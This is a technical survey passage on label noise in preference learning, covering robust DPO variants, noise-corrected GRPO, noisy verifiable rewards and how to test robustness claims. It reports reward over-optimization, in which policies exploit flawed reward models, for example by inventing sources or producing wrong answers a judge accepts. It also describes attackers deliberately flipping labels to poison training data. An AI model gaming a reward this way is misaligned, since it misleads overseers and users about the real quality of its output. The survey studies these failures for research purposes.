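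The simulated errors suited FA-DPO, because a logistic model on the same kind of features determined which labels were flipped. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. But these features, like the others, do not record which response is longer, and a bias towards long answers depends on that. Labellers with this bias make mistakes only when the short answer is better. FA-DPO must give the same flip probability to a pair where the short answer is better and a pair where the long one is, if the answers in both pairs have the same two lengths. In the earlier example, where this bias made 20% of all labels wrong, a flip probability of 20% for every pair would lower the better short answer's win probability to zero, as rDPO did.

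An engineer could add a feature to the regression for whether the marked winner is the longer response. But a policy trained on the biased labels will tend to agree with them, so the regression would need evidence from another source that long winners are often wrong.

### Giving each pair its own offset

R3M makes no attempt to predict where errors occur. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an offset $\delta_i$ to the margin of each pair, so that a surprising label can be explained by its offset instead of by the reward. A penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ discourages offsets where they are not needed. For a fixed reward model, the best offset is

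$$\delta_i=\max\left(\ln\left(\tfrac1\lambda-1\right)-m_i,\;0\right)$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, the threshold $\ln(1/\lambda-1)$ is 0.85. A pair with a margin of 2 gets no offset, and one with a margin of −2 gets an offset of 2.85, which brings it up to the threshold. Every pair that starts below the threshold then has a loss slope of $-\lambda$. R3M is therefore equivalent to the ordinary logistic loss with a cap on each label's influence. The pair with a margin of −2 has 2.5 times the influence of the pair with a margin of 2, compared with 7.4 times under the ordinary loss. R3M never removes a pair's influence completely or reverses it.

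In a theorem, Bukharin and colleagues bound the average squared error of the learned rewards by a term proportional to

$$\frac{s+K}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $s$ the number of corrupted ones and $K$ the number of possible prompt–response combinations. The bound shrinks to zero only if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$, for example from 100 wrong labels in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If 10% of labels are always wrong, it levels off. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that the best value of every offset is zero, since a unit of offset costs at least as much as it can ever save. It therefore applies equally to ordinary reward learning and does not show that the offsets help.

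The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with three kinds of noise and measured performance as a share of what training on the true reward achieved. With the strongest Bradley–Terry noise, R3M raised the share from 0.79 to 0.89, from 0.53 to 0.66 and from 0.36 to 0.65 for the three robots. It did better than the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 comparisons, though many differences were small relative to the variation between runs. They also report that a DPO version of R3M beat plain DPO on dialogue and summarisation.

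### Newer methods that use the policy's own margins

In each batch, *CompassDPO* mixes the reversed loss into a few pairs with strongly negative margins, up to a fixed budget, and softens the highest remaining losses without removing them. On safety data with no added flips, its win rates on four models were 12 to 16 points above those of plain DPO. But Dr. DPO, which reweights pairs by a single formula, came within 1.3 to 2.5 points of it, so most of the gain did not require a budget or reversal.

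RW-DPO (Luo et al.) gives each pair an unknown weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and models the chance of the stored label as $w_ip+(1-w_i)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that DPO would assign to that label. A pair with weight 1 trains as in DPO, a pair with weight one half has no effect, and a pair with weight 0 counts as reversed. Without a penalty, the best weight would be 1 whenever $p$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. RW-DPO therefore penalises low weights, which keeps a pair's weight high unless $p$ is well below one half.

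Margins grow during training, so the method first divides them by a robust measure of their spread. In the language-model runs, a pair kept its full weight unless its scaled margin was below −0.85. In the first update, a scaled margin of −1 gives a weight of 0.91, and −2 gives 0.66. If the spread is 1, the slope for the pair at −2 shrinks from −0.88 to −0.09. With these settings, the weights always stay above one half, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspect labels but did not reverse any.

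The comparison method, PLC-DPO, uses a fixed formula to estimate from a pair's margin whether its label is clean, flipped or a tie. It then mixes the losses for those three cases. The table adds the robust methods to the earlier results for plain DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each win rate is against DPO trained on unflipped labels, after two passes over the data.

| Added flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
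|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

DPO's win rate fell by 11 points when the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, while the win rates of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did not fall. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so part of their advantage comes from something other than handling the added flips, such as coping with errors in the original labels or training better on hard pairs.

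It is unlikely that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did better because they found the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped and measured where each correction went. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its total weight on reversed labels, but targeted flipped pairs no better than random selection would. RW-DPO targeted them better, with 26 to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, yet its win rates were almost the same. Accuracy on clean preference pairs fell slightly for both. The researchers computed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which may have memorised wrong labels by then. PLC-DPO may therefore have targeted flipped pairs better earlier in training.

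### Better scores without a better direction

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show more clearly what judging pairs one by one can recover. The table gives the angle, in radians, between the estimated and true weights of a linear preference model. A smaller angle means a better ranking of new items. In the last column, 5 or 10% of labels were flipped, all of them on pairs whose true scores differ by at least 3.5.

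| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature | Flips on obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| Plain logistic loss | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

No method improved the angle by more than about 2% against random flips. RW-DPO reduced the total error in the weights by 40%, but mostly by restoring their size, which random flips shrink. This is consistent with the limit on what one label can reveal. Most flips fall on pairs where a contradictory label is only weak evidence of a flip, and the information in those flipped labels is lost.

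On obvious pairs, RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels, while PLC-DPO found 99% but wrongly flagged 15%. RW-DPO also removed most of the damage to the angle on these pairs, so per-pair methods seem most useful against careless mistakes on easy questions. These methods did little against flips that followed an irrelevant feature, which resemble a shared bias.

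### When a model trusts its own mistakes

Suppose a policy assigns only a 10% chance that the short answer, which has the right year for the Berlin Wall, beats the long, wrong one, while 70% of labels favour the short answer. With a reliability of 0.8, each correct label gets a weight of 0.31 and each wrong one a weight of 0.97. A filter that drops labels weighted below 0.5 will delete all the correct ones. Training on the remaining labels, which all agree with the policy, makes it more confident, so correct labels get even lower weights in the next round.

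Soft weights are safer. In the same example, RE-PO's update still moves the policy towards the short answer, but at about a fifth of the speed of plain DPO. Cao and colleagues say their method might fail if it started from a badly misaligned model. They report no such failure in their experiments, which all began with well-trained chatbots.

Annotators with unusual tastes face a similar problem. An annotator might prefer short answers when 70% of people prefer long ones. A policy that has learned the majority's taste gives each of her choices a 30% chance. If all her labels are on such questions, successive full updates lower her reliability from 0.90 to 0.79, 0.62 and then 0.41. Once her reliability is below 0.5, RE-PO treats her choice of a short answer as evidence for the long one. If half of her labels are on questions where the policy gives her choice a 90% chance, her reliability settles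 at about 0.81. How much a method discounts a minority therefore depends on how much its members agree with the majority on other questions.

Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of MultiPref's annotators and found that most scored close to 1, while a minority scored much lower. They describe this minority as noisy annotators. But Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements in the same dataset to individual taste and unclear prompts. Asking the low-scoring annotators the same questions again would help distinguish noise from these other causes.

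### Warm starts, second models and trusted labels

Methods commonly let one part of the system learn before it starts correcting the other. CompassDPO reverses no labels during the first 30% of training. FA-DPO trains its flip model first, then alternates between its two models. Xu and colleagues tested this on a cleaned version of the HH dialogues with 20% of the labels flipped. Training the flip model first raised accuracy on clean test pairs from 77–85% to 97–99%, depending on how often training switched between the two models.

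RW-DPO starts from a policy trained with DPO. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with strong enough preferences, RW-DPO then finds the right direction and the detectable flipped labels, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. But the starting policy must already point in the right direction, and errors that depend on content can prevent this. The theorem also does not cover the settings used for the language model, where the weights never fall below one half.

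Waiting longer before correcting labels is also risky, because a model can memorise wrong labels, and its predictions will then match them. One way to avoid this is to train two models on separate halves of the data and use each to check the labels in the other half, which it hasn't memorised. But if all the labellers favour long answers, both models will learn that bias and miss the errors it causes.

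Only labels from a trusted source can expose that. An engineer could ask experts to check 200 of the pairs that a method flags, without showing them the stored labels. The share of wrong labels among these tells her what to do:

- If clearly more than half are wrong, reversing the flagged labels adds information.
- If about half are wrong, the flagged labels contain almost no information, and dropping them costs little.
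- If far fewer are wrong, she should keep them, perhaps with less weight.

When RW-DPO was used on the language model, only 24 to 50% of the labels it flagged had been flipped, depending on the flip rate. When 24% are flipped, a flagged label is still worth about 27% of a clean one, and reversing it would do harm. The experts should also check some unflagged pairs, because RW-DPO's flags missed about 70% of the flips in these runs and a bias that the model shares will be hidden among the unflagged pairs.

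### Trimming against deliberate flips

An attacker does the most damage by reversing labels on obvious pairs, because those wrong labels have the strongest influence on the model. Bukharin and colleagues simulated this by flipping the pairs with the largest true differences in each batch. At the highest flip rate tested, the three robots reached only 0.08 to 0.21 of normal performance with the ordinary loss. R3M, which limits each label's influence, raised this only to 0.16 to 0.26.

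Trimming removes such pairs altogether. One fits a model, deletes the pairs that contradict it most strongly or would change it most, and fits it again. In the simulation with flips on obvious pairs, trimming found 94% of the flipped labels, deleted only 0.4% of the correct ones and reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.095, almost as far as RW-DPO did. It did not reduce the angle under random flips.

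Trimming can remove many honest labels when nobody knows how many the attacker changed. Suppose an attacker has altered 200 of 20,000 pairs. If the engineer trims 5% to be safe, she deletes 1,000 pairs, of which at least 800 are honest. Trimming removes the labels that most surprise the model, and the honest ones among them often concern difficult prompts or unusual tastes.

Trimming can also delete honest labels. If the 200 altered labels all concern one product and outnumber the honest ones about it, the model will learn the attacker's preference, and the honest labels will look like outliers. Trimming more pairs then makes the problem worse. Protection has to come from outside the model, for instance from a limit on how many labels each account may supply about one product.

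## How label errors reach the policy through the reward

A search ranker orders existing pages, so a mistake in its scores can only move those pages up or down. In RLHF, the policy writes new responses, and training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of response, the policy can learn to produce that kind most of the time.

This effect can be large because the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses cites an invented source, and the reward model wrongly scores these responses one point higher than all the others. The best policy then invents a source in 0.7% of its responses with $\beta=0.5$, 13% with $\beta=0.2$ and 96% with $\beta=0.1$. An engineer who checked the reward model on 200 ordinary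 responses would probably see no examples of the mistake.

### Random and persistent errors

Some reward errors change each time a response is scored. If a scorer adds or subtracts one point at random each time, the average error over 100 similar responses is typically about 0.1 points. The policy learns more slowly but has nothing to exploit, because no kind of response is overrated on average.

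A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors persist even when random label flips caused them. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped at random and that a feature, such as an invented source, distinguishes the responses in only three training pairs. The chance that at least two of those three labels are wrong is about 10%. With 100 such features, the reward model may therefore learn the wrong preference for about ten of them. Without more preference pairs to correct these errors, the policy exploits them further as it trains.

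On features with plenty of labels, random flips mostly shrink the differences between rewards. This does less harm than reversing them, because the policy depends on the reward only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so smaller differences act much like a larger $\beta$. Nishimori and colleagues prove a guarantee of improvement only for rewards in the right order, so it does not cover a reward model that has learned ten features the wrong way round.

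### Optimising against a reward model trained on flipped labels

Over-optimization is when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by treating a "gold" reward model as the truth and training a policy against an imperfect copy, the proxy. Later researchers have used the same design to measure the effect of label noise.

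*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one proxy reward model with 3 billion parameters on clean labels and another after flipping 30% of the labels at random, then optimised a policy against each with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold score rose throughout training with the clean proxy but fell late in training with the noisy one, and the policy trained against the noisy proxy also moved further from the reference model. The final win rate was 74.3% with the clean proxy and 48.7% with the noisy one. This gap of about 26 points is larger than the loss DPO showed on similar dialogues with 40% added flips, though the models and judges differed.

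Lower rates of label noise also do harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise in the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy reward model lowered the gold reward of every algorithm tested. In a separate human evaluation, plain PPO had improved the policy by step 79 but made it much worse by step 158. The proxy reward rose throughout, so stopping where it was highest would have selected the worse policy.

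Experiments with noisy preferences typically flip the labels on a fixed share of pairs at random, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real errors depend on the prompt, and that labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If their errors on such prompts are also biased in one direction, experiments with random flips probably understate what a policy can exploit.

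### Correcting the reward in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that each response is either right ($r^*=1$) or wrong ($r^*=0$) and that the scorer makes random mistakes. It rewards a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate, and fails to reward a right one with probability $\rho^-$, the false-negative rate. The average observed reward is then

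$$\mathbb E[\tilde r]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Solving for $r^*$ gives the corrected reward, which resembles the unbiased loss of rDPO:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.14. The corrected rewards then average exactly 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones.

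Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division, as the Dr. GRPO variant does, or divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. The table gives accuracy with Dr. GRPO on school mathematics problems, except for entries marked as code.

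| Model | Source of errors | $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Added | 0.1, 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Added | 0.3, 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Added | 0.1, 0.2 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath reward model | 0.02, 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath reward model | 0.02, 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | Mistral reward model | 0.53, 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
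| Llama-3.2-1B, code | Mistral reward model | 0.53, 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Without added errors, Qwen reached 74.3% and Llama 65.7%. The corrected Llama model beat the clean one by five points. Removing the bias does not explain this gain, because the correction can at best restore the clean update on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction can also act as regularization, but the clean run may have scored low by chance.

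The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the Dr. GRPO correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1.7 for the AceMath reward model. Apart from the overall step size, this is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 1.7. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. With clean rewards, the best policy is right 65% of the time. If $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are both 0.2, that falls to 45%, and either the correction or a smaller $\beta$ brings it back to 65%. Comparing the correction with a well-tuned $\beta$ would show whether using the estimated error rates improves on tuning $\beta$ alone.

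The correction also treats a reward model's errors as random. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates from known answers, some deliberately corrupted. A policy's own wrong answers may be harder to detect than the corrupted ones, and the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the reward model always accepts.

### Four studies of right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running unit tests on code. The check can also be wrong, and four papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this matters.

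*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a 2025 finding that training on entirely wrong answers works almost as well as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and after removing these they found no safe level of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found only small losses at moderate noise, though its text is more cautious than its title. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that tolerance depends on the model and the task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derived the point at which learning reverses.

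| Study | How rewards go wrong | Models and tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed: the answer key contains the model's own wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5 points below clean training at 10% wrong, 9.8 at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed: human errors in 62% of 600 examples | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points below training on corrected examples |
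| Plesner and colleagues | Redrawn at each encounter: all test results for a group of responses flip together | Mainly Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | Within 1 point of clean up to 20%, 2 points below at 30%, about 8 at 40% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fixed: the key contains the model's most frequent wrong answer | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters; mathematics, science and graph problems | Mostly close to clean up to 30%; Qwen still gains at 70% in mathematics and science; Llama in those subjects, and Qwen on graphs, get worse from 50% |
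| Rad and colleagues | Random false positives and false negatives | Qwen2.5-3B, Python programs | Learning reverses when false positives are more common than true positives |

### When learning reverses

The analysis by Rad and colleagues uses the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates:

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+$$

A right response earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so $J$ is the average advantage of being right before GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of wrong responses to a prompt and $\eta$ the learning rate, then in a simplified model

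$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The share of wrong responses falls toward zero if $J$ is positive, rises toward one if $J$ is negative, and does not change systematically if $J=0$. In the Python experiments, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the rate of learning but not its final result, as long as $J$ stays above zero. The slowdown can still be severe. If both error rates are 25%, $J$ is 0.5, and learning is half as fast as with clean rewards when half of the responses are wrong, and about a ninth as fast when only 1% are wrong. With a fixed training budget, slower learning means lower accuracy. A strong KL penalty also lowers the final accuracy, which is why El Mansouri and colleagues could prove that noise leads to a worse final result.

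### What explains the disagreement

The most important difference is whether the errors are redrawn or fixed. Suppose half of the prompts have a wrong answer in the key, and 30% of the policy's wrong responses to those prompts match it. Right responses to those prompts earn no reward, so $J$ is −0.3 there and 1 on the other half, which averages to 0.35. If errors were redrawn so that $J$ was 0.35 on every prompt, the policy would move towards the right answer everywhere. With a fixed key, training pushes it towards the wrong answer on the prompts where the key is wrong.

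Zhu and Kang observed this kind of reinforcement. With an entirely wrong answer key, the model earned 149% more reward during training than with the correct key, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its output also became less varied, and it solved fewer problems than before training when allowed several attempts at each.

Fixed errors also explain why a correction based on one overall error rate may fail. Zhu and Kang gave such a method the true noise rate when 50% of the answers were wrong, and it did not consistently beat plain GRPO. They did not test El Mansouri and colleagues' version, but one pair of error rates for all prompts cannot make a negative $J$ positive on prompts where the answer key is wrong.

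The effect of label errors also depends on how they are grouped. When every result in a group flips, each advantage changes its sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one, but the comparison between responses is otherwise intact. Flipping responses separately distorts the comparison within the group. At a flip rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues measured a final score for Qwen3 8B of 0.883 with whole-group flips and 0.863 with separate flips (from only two runs), compared with 0.884 for clean training. The whole-group result therefore probably overstates the tolerance for other kinds of noise.

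Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Zhu and Kang measure how much worse a model does than one trained on clean rewards, while Rahman and colleagues also check whether it improves on its starting level. A model can gain 20 points over its starting level and still end 5 points below one trained on clean rewards.

The two studies' results at low noise differ less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could, by itself, be due to chance, although losses grew steadily as they added more wrong answers. Plesner and colleagues tested on only 90 problems, and their 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Neither study can establish whether it is harmless for 10 or 20% of rewards to be wrong.

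### What remains unexplained

Zhu and Kang, like Rahman and colleagues, put a model's own wrong answers in the answer key and trained Qwen models on mathematics, but the two studies draw different conclusions about high noise. Their models differed in size, and Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so every problem offered some right responses to reinforce. An answer that the model gives often and the original key counts as wrong may also be right. If 16% of the answers they inserted as wrong were in fact right, 70% noise would be 59%.

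Rahman and colleagues explain the differences between models by how well the reasoning in a response supports its answer. Llama often reached right answers in mathematics through reasoning that did not justify them, and it fitted wrong answer keys almost as quickly as right ones, which suggests memorisation. To test their explanation, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, after which it could learn from a key with 70% wrong answers. This is good evidence that prior training matters, but it does not explain why Zhu and Kang found substantial losses with a Qwen model that already had extensive mathematical training.

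When Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. But the theory predicts little change, because almost no response matches a random answer and $J$ is therefore close to zero. The drop may come from dividing by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is 3.9, so a meaningless guess gets a very large update.

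### What carries over to preferences

All four studies use correctness labels, which mark a single response as right or wrong. A preference label identifies only the better of two responses, and both may be wrong. The 30% and 70% tolerances therefore do not apply to preference flip rates. Zhu and Kang leave open whether their findings hold for open-ended tasks.

Redrawn errors also have no close equivalent in standard RLHF, where the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. They are more relevant when new people judge each response during training. The GRPO correction is hard to transfer as well, because El Mansouri and colleagues count every positive score as right. This makes sense for a reward model trained to recognise correct answers, but not for a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores have no meaningful zero.

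Wrong preference labels can also reverse learning. For random preference flips, the counterpart of $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, which is negative when more than half of the labels are wrong. As with a wrong answer key, the direction of learning depends on the value within each group of similar cases. If labellers share a taste for length, that value can be negative on pairs where the short answer is better, and the policy will then learn to write long answers in those cases.

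Persistent errors are dangerous here too. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that judged whether the code would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of tests the code actually passed peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, that share ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with clean training. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, but the pattern is the same as in RLHF with a noisy reward model.

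## Testing a claim of robustness

Almost every paper that proposes a robust method includes an experiment in which the method beats plain training on noisy labels. To find out whether the advantage would hold on her own data, an engineer can run a test in this order:

1. Choose the errors to add, including at least one kind that depends on a feature such as length.
2. Set aside a test set whose labels she trusts.
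3. Train a plain model, such as ordinary DPO, on the same noisy data.
4. Give every method the same tuning budget and the same information.
5. Vary the flip rate, starting with no added flips.
6. Repeat every run with several random seeds.
7. Measure both the share of clean pairs that the model orders correctly and the quality of its output.

The list also helps readers judge a published result, because a mistake at any step can make a method look more robust than it is.

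### Why random flips are the easiest test

Most experiments add random flips, which leave most labels correct on every kind of pair as long as the flip rate is below one half. At the same overall flip rate, a bias toward longer answers can make most labels wrong on pairs where the shorter answer is better. For example, if those pairs make up 40% of the data and contain all the errors, an overall flip rate of 30% means that three-quarters of their labels are wrong.

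Luo and colleagues make a similar point about linear models with symmetrically distributed features. In these models, random label flips leave the direction of the learned weights unchanged, but flips that depend on a feature can turn the weights towards that feature.

A method that handles random label flips well can therefore still do badly when the flips are biased. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dialogues and flipped labels in a way that favoured shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO ordered fewer test pairs correctly than plain DPO. In the CompassDPO experiments, however, Dr. DPO beat plain DPO by 11 points on a model of the same size with 30% random flips.

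### Simulated teachers for robots

Research on simulated robots has tested a wider range of errors. In 2021, *B-Pref* introduced a set of artificial teachers that compare clips of a robot's movement. One always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and each of the others departs from this in a single way:

- The "Mistake" teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- The "Stoc" teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model.
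- The "Myopic" teacher gives most weight to the end of a clip, so a moment ten steps before the end counts only about a third as much as the last one.
- The "Equal" teacher declares a tie when the clips are close.
- The "Skip" teacher declines to answer when both clips are bad.

Two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, and label smoothing did not help. Ties and skipped questions did little harm, and on a four-legged robot they gave better results than perfect answers to every question.

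Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the errors depend on the clips themselves. They mainly tested the denoising method from *RIME* (2024), which keeps labels that fit the reward model's prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it, and compared it with plain learners such as PEBBLE. The table gives average returns over five runs, with RIME first and PEBBLE second. "Closest pairs" means that all the wrong labels are on the pairs that the current reward model scores most similarly. "Close and similar pairs" also takes into account how alike the two movements are.

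| Robot and flip rate | Random flips | Closest pairs | Close and similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309, 234 | 2, 188 | 0.04, 280 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313, 130 | 195, 146 | 156, 154 |
| Walker, 30% | 363, 535 | 498, 280 | 369, 391 |

RIME failed completely on HalfCheetah when the wrong labels were on close pairs, although PEBBLE still learned. This is probably because a wrong label on a near-tie only weakly contradicts the prediction, so RIME accepts it. On Quadruped, RIME's large lead under random flips disappeared when the errors fell on close and similar pairs.

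The results on Walker do not fit this pattern, and the runs varied widely. RIME's 75-point lead on HalfCheetah under random flips is smaller than its standard error of about 79 points, while its 280-point deficit is about three standard errors.

RIME had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 54 of the 84 comparisons with structured errors on the three robots. Their abstract therefore overstates the case against RIME in claiming that methods without denoising can beat it in most settings. RIME did lose to PEBBLE in all eight comparisons on HalfCheetah with errors on closest pairs or on close and similar pairs.

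Structured errors can also be easier to learn from than random ones. When a small vision-language model judged images of a pole-balancing task, 45.8% of its labels were wrong. The agent trained on them reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where the wrong order does little harm.

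### Does the type of noise matter after all?

These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that three kinds of noise did similar harm when their rates were equal. Part of the explanation is the same as for Wu's low-margin flips, because Li and colleagues also reversed every label on the closest pairs.

The 2024 study also tested only plain DPO. Across six robot tasks and four flip rates, RIME's return was lower with errors on the closest pairs than with random flips in 19 of 24 cases. PEBBLE's return was lower in only 11 of 24, about what one would expect if the type of noise made no difference. Part of this difference between the methods may be because random flips had already brought PEBBLE close to failure on some tasks, so its return had little room to fall.

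One mixture of errors harmed PEBBLE more than random flips did in 11 of 12 cases on the walking robots, but in only 3 of 12 on robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues had also tried several settings for the mixture and chosen one for each walking robot and flip rate, which gave it an advantage over random flips in the walking-robot comparison.

The type of noise therefore seems to matter most for methods that rely on an assumption about it. The 2024 finding is reasonable evidence about plain DPO under mild kinds of noise, but it doesn't justify testing a denoising method only on random flips.

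### "0% noise" and clean tests

Added flips combine with the errors already in a dataset, as in the earlier calculation for the HH labels. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 20% at random gives a total of $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2=0.32$, or 32% rather than 40%, because some flips correct wrong labels. A graph labelled "0 to 40%" would then cover true error rates of 20% to 44%. Several robust methods beat plain DPO even with no added flips, so the experimenter should report each method's drop from that starting point as well as its final score. The drop alone is not enough, because a method that starts with a low score may have little room to fall.

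The test set needs better labels than the training set. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 20% of test pairs, but biased labellers chose the longer one in every pair. A model that has learned to always pick the longer answer scores 100% on these labels, and a model that always picks the better answer scores 80%. Correct labels would reverse the two scores.

A biased judge causes the same problem when the test compares whole responses. If an AI judge shares the labellers' preference for length, its win rates will favour the model that writes the longest answers. The engineer should have experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially where the shorter response seems better.

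### Equal tuning and equal information

A method that gets more tuning runs has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose an engineer tries ten settings that are in fact equally good and measures each one's win rate on a different set of 2,000 prompts. The best of the ten will appear about 1.7 points better than it is. She should therefore choose settings on one set of data and report results on another.

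The comparison by Luo and colleagues was uneven in this respect. They chose a threshold for their method, RW-DPO, from three values on one training run, but used PLC-DPO with its published settings. They also gave cDPO and rDPO the exact rate of added flips, which a user would have to estimate. But that rate is too low if the original labels also contain errors. In the 32% example, cDPO and rDPO would have been given a rate of 20%.

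Knowing the type of error is just as valuable. In an extra experiment, Li and colleagues assumed that wrong labels fell on pairs of similar movements and gave those pairs less weight. With the correct flip rate, this consistently improved on RIME. The result gives an idea of what is possible, but users can't do the same without knowing where the errors are.

The methods being compared should also get equal computing time. Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, measures how much each pair's margin falls after a small, harmful change to the model, and gives less weight to pairs whose margin falls more. Each training step takes about twice as long as in SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The researchers therefore also trained SimPO for two passes over the data, which raised its length-adjusted win rate from 32.1% to 33.0%, still below GAPO's 35.7% after one pass.

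### How many prompts a win rate needs

If a model wins a share $p$ of comparisons on $n$ prompts, the 95% interval for its win rate is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, with 2,000 prompts, this is ±2.2 points. If two win rates come from separate sets of prompts, the interval for the gap between them is wider by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or ±3.1 points. To narrow it to ±2 points, one needs

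$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times2\times0.25}{0.02^2}\approx4{,}800$$

prompts for each method. Even then, a test would detect a true gap of 2 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,800 prompts each.

Luo and colleagues reasonably say that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO match. They report average win rates of 54.1% for RW-DPO and 54.0% for PLC-DPO, on 2,000 prompts with three seeds at each of three flip rates. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points would take about 1.9 million prompts per method if each method were tested on separate prompts. The order also changed with the flip rate, with PLC-DPO ahead at 10% and 20% and RW-DPO ahead at 30%.

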